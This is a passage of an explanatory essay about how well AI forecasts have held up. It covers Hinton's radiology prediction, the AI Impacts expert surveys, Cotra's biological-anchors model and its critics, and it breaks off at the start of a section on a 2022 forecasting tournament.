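In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, had given physicians and surgeons a 0.4% chance of automation, though they did not score radiologists separately.

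Radiology looked like an ideal target because the images are digital and hospitals have large archives of them, each with a specialist's report. In 2017 a Stanford team trained a program called CheXNet on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, and it detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists. Such programs often did worse at hospitals whose images they hadn't trained on. By 2025 US regulators had authorized hundreds of AI products for radiology, most of which look for one or a few problems.

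The best evidence from practice comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening with over 100,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software sorted the images by risk and only the riskiest got two readers. Radiologists in that group had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers. General-purpose models were weaker in 2025. On a set of 50 difficult cases, radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-5 got 30% right. Within months Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51%, ahead of trainee radiologists' 45%, and models have improved considerably since.

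For narrow tasks, then, Hinton was close to right about the technology, but his advice was bad. Training a radiologist in the United States takes at least nine years after college, so students who followed his advice in 2016 would be missing from hospitals now. In 2025, according to an essay by Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*, US training programs offered a record 1,208 places, and average pay was about $520,000, up 48% since 2015, or roughly 9% after inflation. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that his prediction had been too broad, that he had meant it to cover only the reading of images, and that it was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and the ten years have now passed as well.

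One explanation is that besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors, choose which scan a patient needs, supervise examinations and perform procedures. A study of three Canadian hospitals found that they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all the interpretation and nobody had to check it, the same number of patients would need 36% fewer radiologists. A 44% saving on reading, as in Sweden, would free only about 16% of their time.

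Sixteen percent is still a lot of radiologists, so the other tasks can't be the whole explanation. Demand also rose. Americans had about 30% more CT scans in 2023 than in 2007, and an aging population needs more of them. Cheaper and faster reading may also lead doctors to order more scans. The number of training places limits how quickly the number of radiologists can grow, which helps explain why their pay rose.

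Liability matters too. Most approved products assist a doctor, who signs the report and takes responsibility for it. If software read scans alone, its maker or the hospital would be liable for any tumor it missed. In 2022 a product called ChestLink won European approval to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only on those that show nothing wrong. American malpractice law can't be the main reason for the shortage, however. Britain's public health service insures its own doctors and has a strong incentive to save money, yet it was still 29% short of radiologists in 2024, according to the Royal College of Radiologists.

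## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

Hinton volunteered his forecast about radiologists on stage. A survey asks the same questions of many researchers, including those who would never announce a date in public. AI Impacts has run such a survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, four times.

In 2016 and 2022 the team invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it widened the invitation to six conferences and journals, and 15% of those invited took part. For the latest round in December 2024, it sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. Portfolio reports that 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so the newest answers are now two years old.

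These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI (every task) and of FAOL (every occupation):

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance moved much less than the year for a 50% chance. It was 2025 in the first survey, 2029 in the second and 2027 in the third. HLMI did not arrive by 2025, an outcome that respondents to the first survey had considered 90% likely.

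The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed until 2022. Respondents to the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* gave 2060, in line with this pattern, even though their milestone was easier. It required machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker. If a much easier milestone gets the same date, respondents may be answering a vaguer question about when AI will be as good as people. A small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined forecast from 2062 to 2076, but the change could easily be due to chance.

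The forecast date for HLMI then moved 13 years earlier between the second and third AI Impacts surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released in the fourteen months between them. Inviting researchers from more venues doesn't seem to be the reason for the change, because Grace and colleagues found that it had no notable effect. Forecasts for narrower tasks moved far less. Among the 32 tasks in both surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. Respondents already expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so the dates had less room to move earlier. Still, ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general sense of how close HLMI was more than their views on particular tasks.

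Forecasters who make full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. AI researchers made two large revisions in a row, both toward earlier dates. This pattern is what we would see if they were too slow to change their minds, but it doesn't prove that they were.

### From answers to a date

The survey puts its questions about dates in two formats, asking half of the respondents for years and the other half for probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023. The median answers were:

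| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked to name the year by which HLMI was as likely as not put it 20 years away, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years did not reach 50% until 40 years. The combined curves also differ by a factor of two, with medians 17 and 34 years away. Nobody knows which format produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally, and their published date of 2047 lies between the two medians.

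One possible cause is that asking for the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely presupposes that it will become that likely at some point. Someone who doubts this can answer 0% for every set year, but must still name a year in the other format. Some people gave such large numbers that the mean answer for the 90% point was about 457,000 years.

The team fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of the answers exactly but usually not all three. The team uses the curve with the smallest total squared error, which Adamczewski found often matched two answers and missed the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such errors distort individual forecasts, but when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match every answer, the combined result barely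 changed.

When the team averages the curves, the headline date is the year in which the mean probability reaches 50%.

Individual forecasts varied widely. Among respondents who named years in 2023, the middle 70% gave dates from 7 to 50 years away (2030 to 2073) for a 50% chance of HLMI. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Respondents didn't seem to know how divided they were. Only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date, and 44% thought they disagreed "not much".

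### Why all occupations come decades after all tasks

In every survey, researchers predicted that full automation of labor (FAOL) would come more than fifty years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But if an occupation is just a set of tasks, FAOL can't come later than HLMI.

Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the respondents really expect machines to become better than people at everything and then sit idle for generations, even while AI does the AI research. Different people answered the two questions, so perhaps no individual expects this. But the team assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held roughly the same beliefs, and their answers must have differed because of something about the questions.

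Grace and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those asked about FAOL may have allowed for wars, bans or economic collapse.

The raw answers make this unlikely to be the main cause. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 35% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 12% chance. If the two are the same event, and only disruption separates the forecasts, respondents must have seen about a 65% chance that a disaster would prevent it within those 20 years. The 10-year answers, 18% and 6%, imply a 67% chance of such a disaster within 10 years. Hardly any AI researchers can have been that pessimistic about the next decade, and the chance of a disaster should be higher over 20 years than over 10.

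Respondents in the FAOL group were also asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, which partly tests the guess that only the word "occupation" makes people think of physical work. The largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. Life, physical and social science came next with 77, followed by healthcare practitioners, management, and arts and media. Some jobs in these categories, such as surgery, require manual skill. But if respondents had seen robotics as the main obstacle, one would expect construction and repair near the top.

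(AI has since advanced fastest in computing and mathematics. The researchers made much the same mistake as Frey and Osborne, and about their own line of work.)

It may matter more that the FAOL group had to think about examples first. Before giving a date for all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then tried to think of the hardest job to automate. This exercise draws attention to the word "all". If there were only ten occupations, each with an independent 80% chance of being automatable by 2060, the chance that all ten would be automatable by then would be 0.8 to the power 10, or about 11%. Someone who reads "every task" in the HLMI question and pictures a generally clever machine may give an answer closer to 80%.

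If so, respondents may have thought more carefully about what "all" requires when they answered the FAOL question. They could still have badly misjudged the hardest jobs, so 2098 isn't necessarily the better forecast.

Other answers in the 2023 survey also suggest that wording produces much of the gap. A further group gave a median probability of 60% that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. If HLMI arrived in 2047, machines would more likely than not be vastly better at every profession by 2077. But the FAOL group did not expect them to be even slightly better at every profession until 2116.

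### Changing the average

A mean and a median can treat the same opinions very differently. Suppose five researchers give these chances of full automation:

| | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers | 0%, 2%, 10%, 60%, 98% | 10%, 50%, 90%, 100%, 100% |
| Mean | 34% | 70% |
| Median | 10% | 90% |

A few people who expect full automation soon raise the mean probability for the early forecast years, and a few who doubt it will ever happen lower the mean for later years. The median gives little weight to either group, so it starts below the mean and ends above it. Adamczewski found this pattern in the survey's forecasts for HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations.

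For FAOL the choice matters a great deal. The probabilities respondents gave for FAOL by 2080 or 2100 fall into two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so a mean of around 50% describes almost nobody's answer. Because so many respondents stay near 0%, the mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

Adamczewski prefers the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement, and chose it mainly for convenience, because the median of the probabilities gives the same result as the median of the years. A good argument for the mean is that it is the probability you should expect to end up with if you pick one researcher at random and trust that person completely. But the mean barely changes when a skeptic becomes more confident. Forecasts of 1% and 10% have a mean of 5.5%, and if the skeptic's forecast drops to 0.1%, the mean is still about 5%. Averaging the odds geometrically would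 make the result fall from 3.2% to 1.0%. However, that method doesn't work on the survey data, because many of the fitted curves give values indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and one such curve is enough to pull the whole average toward that extreme.

Adamczewski also combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast. Together with the switch to medians, this gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The survey's well-known date of 2047 came from the same answers, analyzed differently. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

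Combining the two makes sense if HLMI and FAOL are the same event and the wording only adds noise, but less sense if respondents had different events in mind, since the result would then be a forecast of neither. Either way, Adamczewski's advice to quote two points on the curve instead of one is sound. People have quoted the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, which makes AI researchers as a group look more confident of an early arrival than they are.

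### Who did not answer

Of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, about 85% didn't take part in 2023 and about 90% didn't in 2024. This skews the results if their opinions differ from those of respondents. For example, if 15% responded and gave HLMI by 2047 a 50% chance on average, and everyone else would have said 40%, the average for the whole group would be 41.5%. More responses from people like those who already took part would not correct the skew.

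In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader named lilly suspected nonresponse bias, arguing that the many AI researchers who aren't very worried about AI's risks may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

Low response rates are normal for surveys of this size. Grace and colleagues cite a review of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the review suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A normal response rate doesn't show that the sample is unbiased, and the team's precautions are better evidence of that. In the first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the team offered people money to take part, which attracts some who have no strong views on the subject. The invitation did not name the survey's topic, so people couldn't easily let their opinions on it determine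 whether they opened the survey. The team also compared respondents with a sample of people who had not replied and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country.

Those checks can't rule out a difference in opinion between two equally senior researchers from the same country. But lilly's objection is more about risk than dates. Researchers who don't worry about AI may think it is far off, or they may expect it soon and welcome it.

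In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace wrote that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the survey's methods, and partly blamed the team's brief account of the 2022 round. The number of people behind each result does confuse readers. To keep the survey short, the team gives most questions to random subsets of respondents, which makes the results less precise but doesn't bias them. In 2023 there were 1,714 answers on HLMI, 774 on FAOL and around 250 on each narrower task.

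The team finds people through their published papers, and the companies building the most advanced AI now publish less at the venues it uses. Portfolio reports that the team thinks researchers at these companies are probably underrepresented. Staff there see unreleased models, and the survey of Anthropic's staff by Sacher and colleagues suggests that they expect much faster progress than outsiders do. Including more of them would probably have brought the dates forward. It is less clear that they would have made the forecasts more accurate, since people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to join such a company.

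### The milestones so far

Nobody can grade the HLMI dates yet, but the surveys also ask about narrower tasks. The 2023 survey had 39 of them. Comparing some of the forecasts with events gives a mixed record:

| Task | Survey | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | About 2020 | On time: a program beat top professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2016 | About 2022 | Later than forecast |
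| Translate text as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | About on time |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | About three years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | About 2050 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python code | 2022 | About 2027 | 2024 at the latest |
| Prove theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish | 2023 | 2045 | 2026 |
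| Solve a major open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 |
| Wire a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet |

A list like this is bound to make the forecasters look too cautious, because a forecast that is too late is proved wrong as soon as AI does the task, while one that is too early can't be proved wrong until its date has passed. In 2026, then, most of the visible mistakes in a 2023 survey will be forecasts that were too late. A fairer test uses only tasks that respondents expected AI to do by now, and they did quite well on the four such tasks from 2016. Their forecasts were close for poker and translation, a few years too late for essays and too early for laundry.

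This bias can't account for the errors in the mathematics forecasts, which range from 19 to 25 years in the table. The 2024 respondents did no better than those of 2023. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives their median date for solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, as about 2054. That was about four years later than the 2023 median, although their date for HLMI was five years earlier. It was also twelve years after the date by which they expected machines to be able to do every task better than people. This combination is odd but not strictly contradictory, because human mathematicians hadn't solved these problems either, and a machine slightly better than the best of them might also have needed years.

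AI did it in less than two years. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. On October 6, it announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, Claude and Levent Alpöge settled the Riemann hypothesis itself. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports.

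The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, and that mathematicians have solved hundreds of long-standing problems with AI since September.

The survey's date of 2054 would be far too late even if AI took another ten years to solve a problem like the Riemann Hypothesis entirely alone. Alpöge's part in the work could count in the survey's favor. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes steering the project toward a combination of two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. But excluding every proof with a human collaborator would still leave OpenAI's results from September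 and October.

If the chance was the same in every year, a median 30 years away implies about a 4.5% chance within two years. A 4.5% forecast for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.91, close to the worst possible score of 1. The survey's actual probability for the first two years may have been somewhat higher, because a few respondents expected a solution soon. Even a well-calibrated group forecasting 39 tasks should see an occasional 5% event. But several of the mathematics forecasts failed together by decades.

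Others also underestimated how soon AI would solve such a problem. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because Todd expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, noted that one week before the Riemann proof appeared, forecasters still expected it around 2035. Knowing a great deal about mathematics evidently didn't help much in predicting what AI could do in the field. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime.

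The same 28 years shouldn't be subtracted from the date for HLMI, because HLMI requires machines to do every task, and the last one they master sets the date. If machines can prove any theorem in 2026 but can't wire a house until 2040, HLMI can't arrive before 2040. Early success in mathematics brings HLMI closer only if it speeds up work on the remaining tasks, for example because AI that is good at mathematics is also good at designing better AI.

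Many of the remaining tasks are physical, and for those the surveys' predicted dates have not been too late. Respondents in 2016 expected robots to fold laundry by about 2022, but the first convincing demonstrations on mixed piles of clothes came around 2024, from robots that worked much more slowly than a store employee. Folding is difficult because a shirt comes out of the dryer in a different shape every time and changes shape whenever the robot pulls on it. The respondents may have pictured a simpler, more repetitive job. In 2023, respondents still expected robots to fold laundry within ten years, and to wire a new house in 17.

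## A forecast from the computing power of the brain, 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which estimated when someone could afford to train a "transformative model". She explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), that such a model would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, so that it doubled in roughly two and a half years. Unlike survey respondents, who don't have to explain how they arrived at a date, Cotra showed every step of her forecast, so critics could change one number and see how the answer changed.

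Cotra thought that the methods of 2020 would probably produce such a model if someone used enough computation, and she looked to biology to estimate how much would be enough. The unit is the operation, one addition or multiplication. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ of them. The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations the brain performs per second.
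2. Use that figure, or another quantity from biology, to estimate how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Cotra did this in six ways, which she called anchors.
3. Weight the anchors and combine them into one probability distribution.
4. Project algorithms, computing prices and spending, and find the chance, for each year, that a project could afford a large enough training run.

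### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second. The simplest anchor assumes that training a transformative model takes as much computation as the brain performs while a person grows up. A person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, and the brain performs 10²⁴ operations in that time. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI learns less efficiently than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. She then largely ruled out amounts of computation that AI companies could already have afforded, since none of them had a transformative model, which raised the median to 10²⁸ operations.

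The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor resembled a tiny worm, performing 10⁴ operations per second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, they would have performed 10⁴¹ operations.

The three neural-network anchors start from the size of the model:

training operations = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

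*F* is the number of operations the model performs while taking in as much information as a person does in one second. *P* is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. *K* × *P*^α is the number of examples it must learn from, and Cotra took *K* ≈ 1,700 and α ≈ 0.8 from theory and from existing models. *H*, the effective horizon, is the length of experience needed to tell whether a small change improved or worsened the model. It is about a second for predicting the next word and could be years for running a company.

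With the medium horizon, the numbers work out like this:

- *F* is 10¹⁶, ten times the brain's rate, because Cotra expected human designs to be less efficient than evolution's.
- *P* is about a thirtieth of that, 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.
- The number of examples is 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁴.
- *H* is 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds.

The product is about 2 × 10³⁵. Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions instead of central values, and got a median of 3 × 10³⁴.

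The short and long horizons have medians of 32 seconds and one year, and Cotra called the choice between them her biggest source of uncertainty. A long horizon may be needed to train a model that learns new skills quickly. People have that ability because evolution selected for it over many generations, and a training process that selects for it might have to let a model learn for months before evaluating it. A short horizon may be enough because human graders can reward a good step immediately, and a model that masters short tasks may also manage longer ones.

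The genome anchor uses the same formula with a horizon of years, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra doubted that so few parameters would be enough. If they were, an AI that learns new video games as fast as a person would have cost a few million dollars to train, and somebody would probably have built one. By her usual formula, it would have cost $200 million.

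According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra gave the neural-network anchors a combined weight of 65%, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were too low.

### When someone could afford it

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, which gives 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2025. She expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and spending to then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She capped the total improvement by 2100 at levels ranging from 100-fold for the lifetime anchor to 100,000-fold for the evolution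 anchor.

For the medium-horizon anchor, the required computation halves every two years, falling to about 5 × 10³³ operations by 2025. The largest affordable run that year is 4 × 10²⁶ operations, too small by a factor of 13 million. Each year, cheaper computing narrows the gap by a factor of 1.32, higher spending by 1.41 and better algorithms by 1.41, for a combined factor of 2.6. At that rate, the gap closes in 2042. Limits on spending and a 1,000-fold limit on algorithmic improvement for this anchor delay the date to 2044.

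The same simplified calculation gives a date for every anchor:

| Anchor | Median operations, with 2020 methods | First affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2036 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2043 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2063 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2078 |

Cotra's full model, which keeps the wide uncertainty around each median, gives a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

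If algorithms improve threefold every year instead of 1.41-fold, the medium-horizon date without the limits moves from 2042 to 2033. With the limits, it stays at 2044, because even the slower rate reaches the maximum 1,000-fold improvement by 2040. The ceiling on algorithmic progress therefore matters as much as the speed, but it has had much less attention.

### The revision of 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, mainly because she now required less of the model. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. Two years later she thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research. If that made the field ten times as fast, the ten years of work that might remain before an AI scientist would take one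 year.

An AI that only has to do AI research can also be trained with a shorter horizon. It can learn from vast amounts of existing code, and programs can be tested quickly. It wouldn't need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does, a requirement that was Cotra's main argument for long horizons. In the table, going from the medium to the short horizon makes the date eight years earlier.

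Her other reasons mattered less. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, but at 2.6-fold growth a year, correcting that moves the forecast date only two or three years earlier. She also expected profits from early AI products to pay for more research, and deep learning had kept improving with scale.

Researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 that the best use of computation calls for more training data than Cotra had assumed for a model of a given size. Cotra had fixed the model's size based on the brain, so more data per parameter meant more computation and a later forecast. A commenter objected that a better training method can't make the goal harder to reach, since everyone can still use the old one. Cotra's reasoning is consistent, but the commenter was right to find it odd, because if a smaller model with more data does the same job,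 Cotra should not have fixed the model's size based on the brain.

Cotra acknowledged that she was under pressure, because a big revision would make her earlier work look bad and most of her friends already believed in early dates. She has since revised her forecast further, and in a written discussion in November 2023 she put her median for AI that can do 99% of remote jobs at about 2036.

### Does the brain tell us anything?

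In a 2021 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the whole approach was a mistake, because one can infer very little about what an artificial design needs from the computation a brain uses. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI had to wait for computers that use so little power. He thought knowing how to build the AI mattered more, and he expected someone to find a better method well before the brute-force one became affordable, though he gave few dates of his own.

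In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, answers that most of this criticism attacks assumptions Cotra never made. He used the estimate as a bound, as the title of his *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* indicates. If brute force would produce AI by 2050, a cleverer method could only produce it sooner. Karnofsky didn't claim that AI would arrive by the route in the model.

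This is a good reply, but it limits what the forecast can show. An upper bound of 2050 counters the view that human-level AI is centuries away. It doesn't help anyone choose between 2030 and 2045, though people widely quoted Cotra's median as if it did. The bound is also not firm, because a developer who can afford a training run might not carry it out. Cotra didn't model regulation, war or anything else that might interrupt AI research.

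In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judges that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not yet appeared. Progress has come from larger training runs and steady improvements to deep learning, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late as a central estimate.

### Thirteen orders of magnitude

The medians of the anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, and the corresponding dates from 2028 to 2078. Two people who agree on every fact about chips and spending can still disagree by fifty years if one trusts the lifetime anchor and the other trusts the evolution anchor. The overall forecast therefore depends on how the anchors are weighted, and Cotra chose the weights by her own judgment.

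Some of the anchors are also questionable in their own right. The evolution anchor counts only nervous systems, and *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that a simulation of evolution would also need a world for the animals to live in. One reply there proposes a graphics card for each of 10 billion human-sized creatures, with each card performing 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That comes to 5 × 10²⁴, half of what Cotra allowed for the nervous systems, so it would hardly change the total. But the reply leaves out the worms, which account for most of the computation in her estimate.

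Alexander points out that the extremes roughly cancel, so dropping every anchor except the medium horizon barely changes the model's date. He admits that this could be luck, and it doesn't justify the range of dates. The average of six guesses may well land near the middle one, even if the middle one is a bad guess.

He also writes that progress in AI has already ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because models now do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not human-level AI. This seems to confuse the length of task that a finished model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the length of experience that gives useful feedback during training. Models that spent most of their training predicting the next word now complete software tasks that take people a day, which if anything favors short horizons. Also, under that anchor, training would take 10³¹ operations, which nobody has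 reached.

The definition of the target causes a similar problem. The formula has no term for economic growth, so "ten times faster growth" affects the answer only through Cotra's sense of how large a model and how long a horizon such growth would require. Epoch AI suspects that she would have used the same anchors for a somewhat different definition. Yet her main reason for moving the date by ten years in 2022 was her decision that automating AI research was enough. The model can't be used to forecast when robots will do all physical work.

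### How the inputs turned out

The forecast's inputs are easier to check than its date. In 2020, when the largest training runs cost a few million dollars, Cotra guessed that the largest run in 2025 would cost $1 billion. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* calls that guess too high. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, cost about $400 million, so the guess was off by a factor of about 2.5.

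| | Cotra's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run, 2025 | $1 billion | About $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Size of the largest run, 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ operations | A few models above 10²⁶ |
| Yearly growth in training computation | About 4-fold to 2025, then 1.9-fold | 4.8-fold from 2020 |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | About 3-fold |

The figure for growth in training computation comes from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, which attributes about a third of the growth to longer training runs, a factor Cotra left out. Runs much longer than a year are unlikely, so that part of the growth can't continue. The slowdown she expected after 2025 has not appeared in data center construction. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data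 center had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The forecast's main error was to underestimate how fast algorithms would improve. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Their 90% interval for the halving time is wide, from 2 to 22 months, but Cotra's figure of two to three and a half years lies outside it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used a different method and estimated a 3.5-fold gain per year.

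Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on a paper about image classifiers, in which the required computation halved every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time for a transformative model because she expected researchers to make faster progress on a narrow benchmark than on something so broad. Alexander attributes the error to the paper's easy target, a level of accuracy that AI had reached in 2012, and says that gains are larger on hard tasks. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had complained early on that Cotra had been careful about the wrong parameters. Marius Hobbhahn, who now heads the AI safety group Apollo Research, objected in 2022 that the model was overconfident because she had entered single values rather than ranges for prices and algorithms.

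Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress has held up even worse than her rate. Threefold gains each year multiply to 729-fold over six years, while for the medium horizon she allowed 1,000-fold by the end of the century.

These growth rates appear to explain only part of the twenty-year error. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, put Epoch AI's figures into a successor to Cotra's model that Davidson had published in 2023. Davidson's model adds the effect of AI on AI research, and originally gave about 2040 for the automation of the whole economy. It assumed that "effective compute", which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data gave about 12-fold. Alexander reports that the correction moves the date to 2030, but according to Crox the growth rates alone move it only to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from Crox's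 estimate that the AI of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which is much harder to check.

The measured rates give a rough idea of where AI stands among the anchors. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 was equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ with 2020 methods. That is more than the median for the lifetime anchor, and the run didn't produce a transformative model, so the anchor now looks less likely than the 5% Cotra gave it. The short-horizon median is still more than a hundred times higher. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* finds that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations are probably possible by 2030, and that electric power would run short first. After ten years of threefold annual gains, such a run would be equivalent to 10³⁴ operations with 2020 methods. That is more than the genome anchor and about a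 third of the medium-horizon median, which Cotra's own rates don't reach until 2044.

This depends on the threefold rate applying to abilities that would transform an economy. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so Cotra's worry about narrow benchmarks applies to their result too. The growth may also slow. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, as companies reach the limits of what they can spend, and that natural text to train on will run out at about the same time. Matching the progress of the six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years.

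## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels, 2022 to 2026

Cotra's date depended on how one person weighted six estimates. A forecasting tournament pools many people's judgments and rewards accuracy. Its organizers can also mix questions about the next few years with questions about 2100, so the short-term questions soon provide some evidence of how well the participants forecast.

### The tournament of 2022

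From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either experts on AI, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and similar threats, or superforecasters, people who had proved unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Participants first forecast alone, then in a team made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in a mixed team, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, because it wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

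Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. On four of these, AI did much better than the participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems for high school students) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
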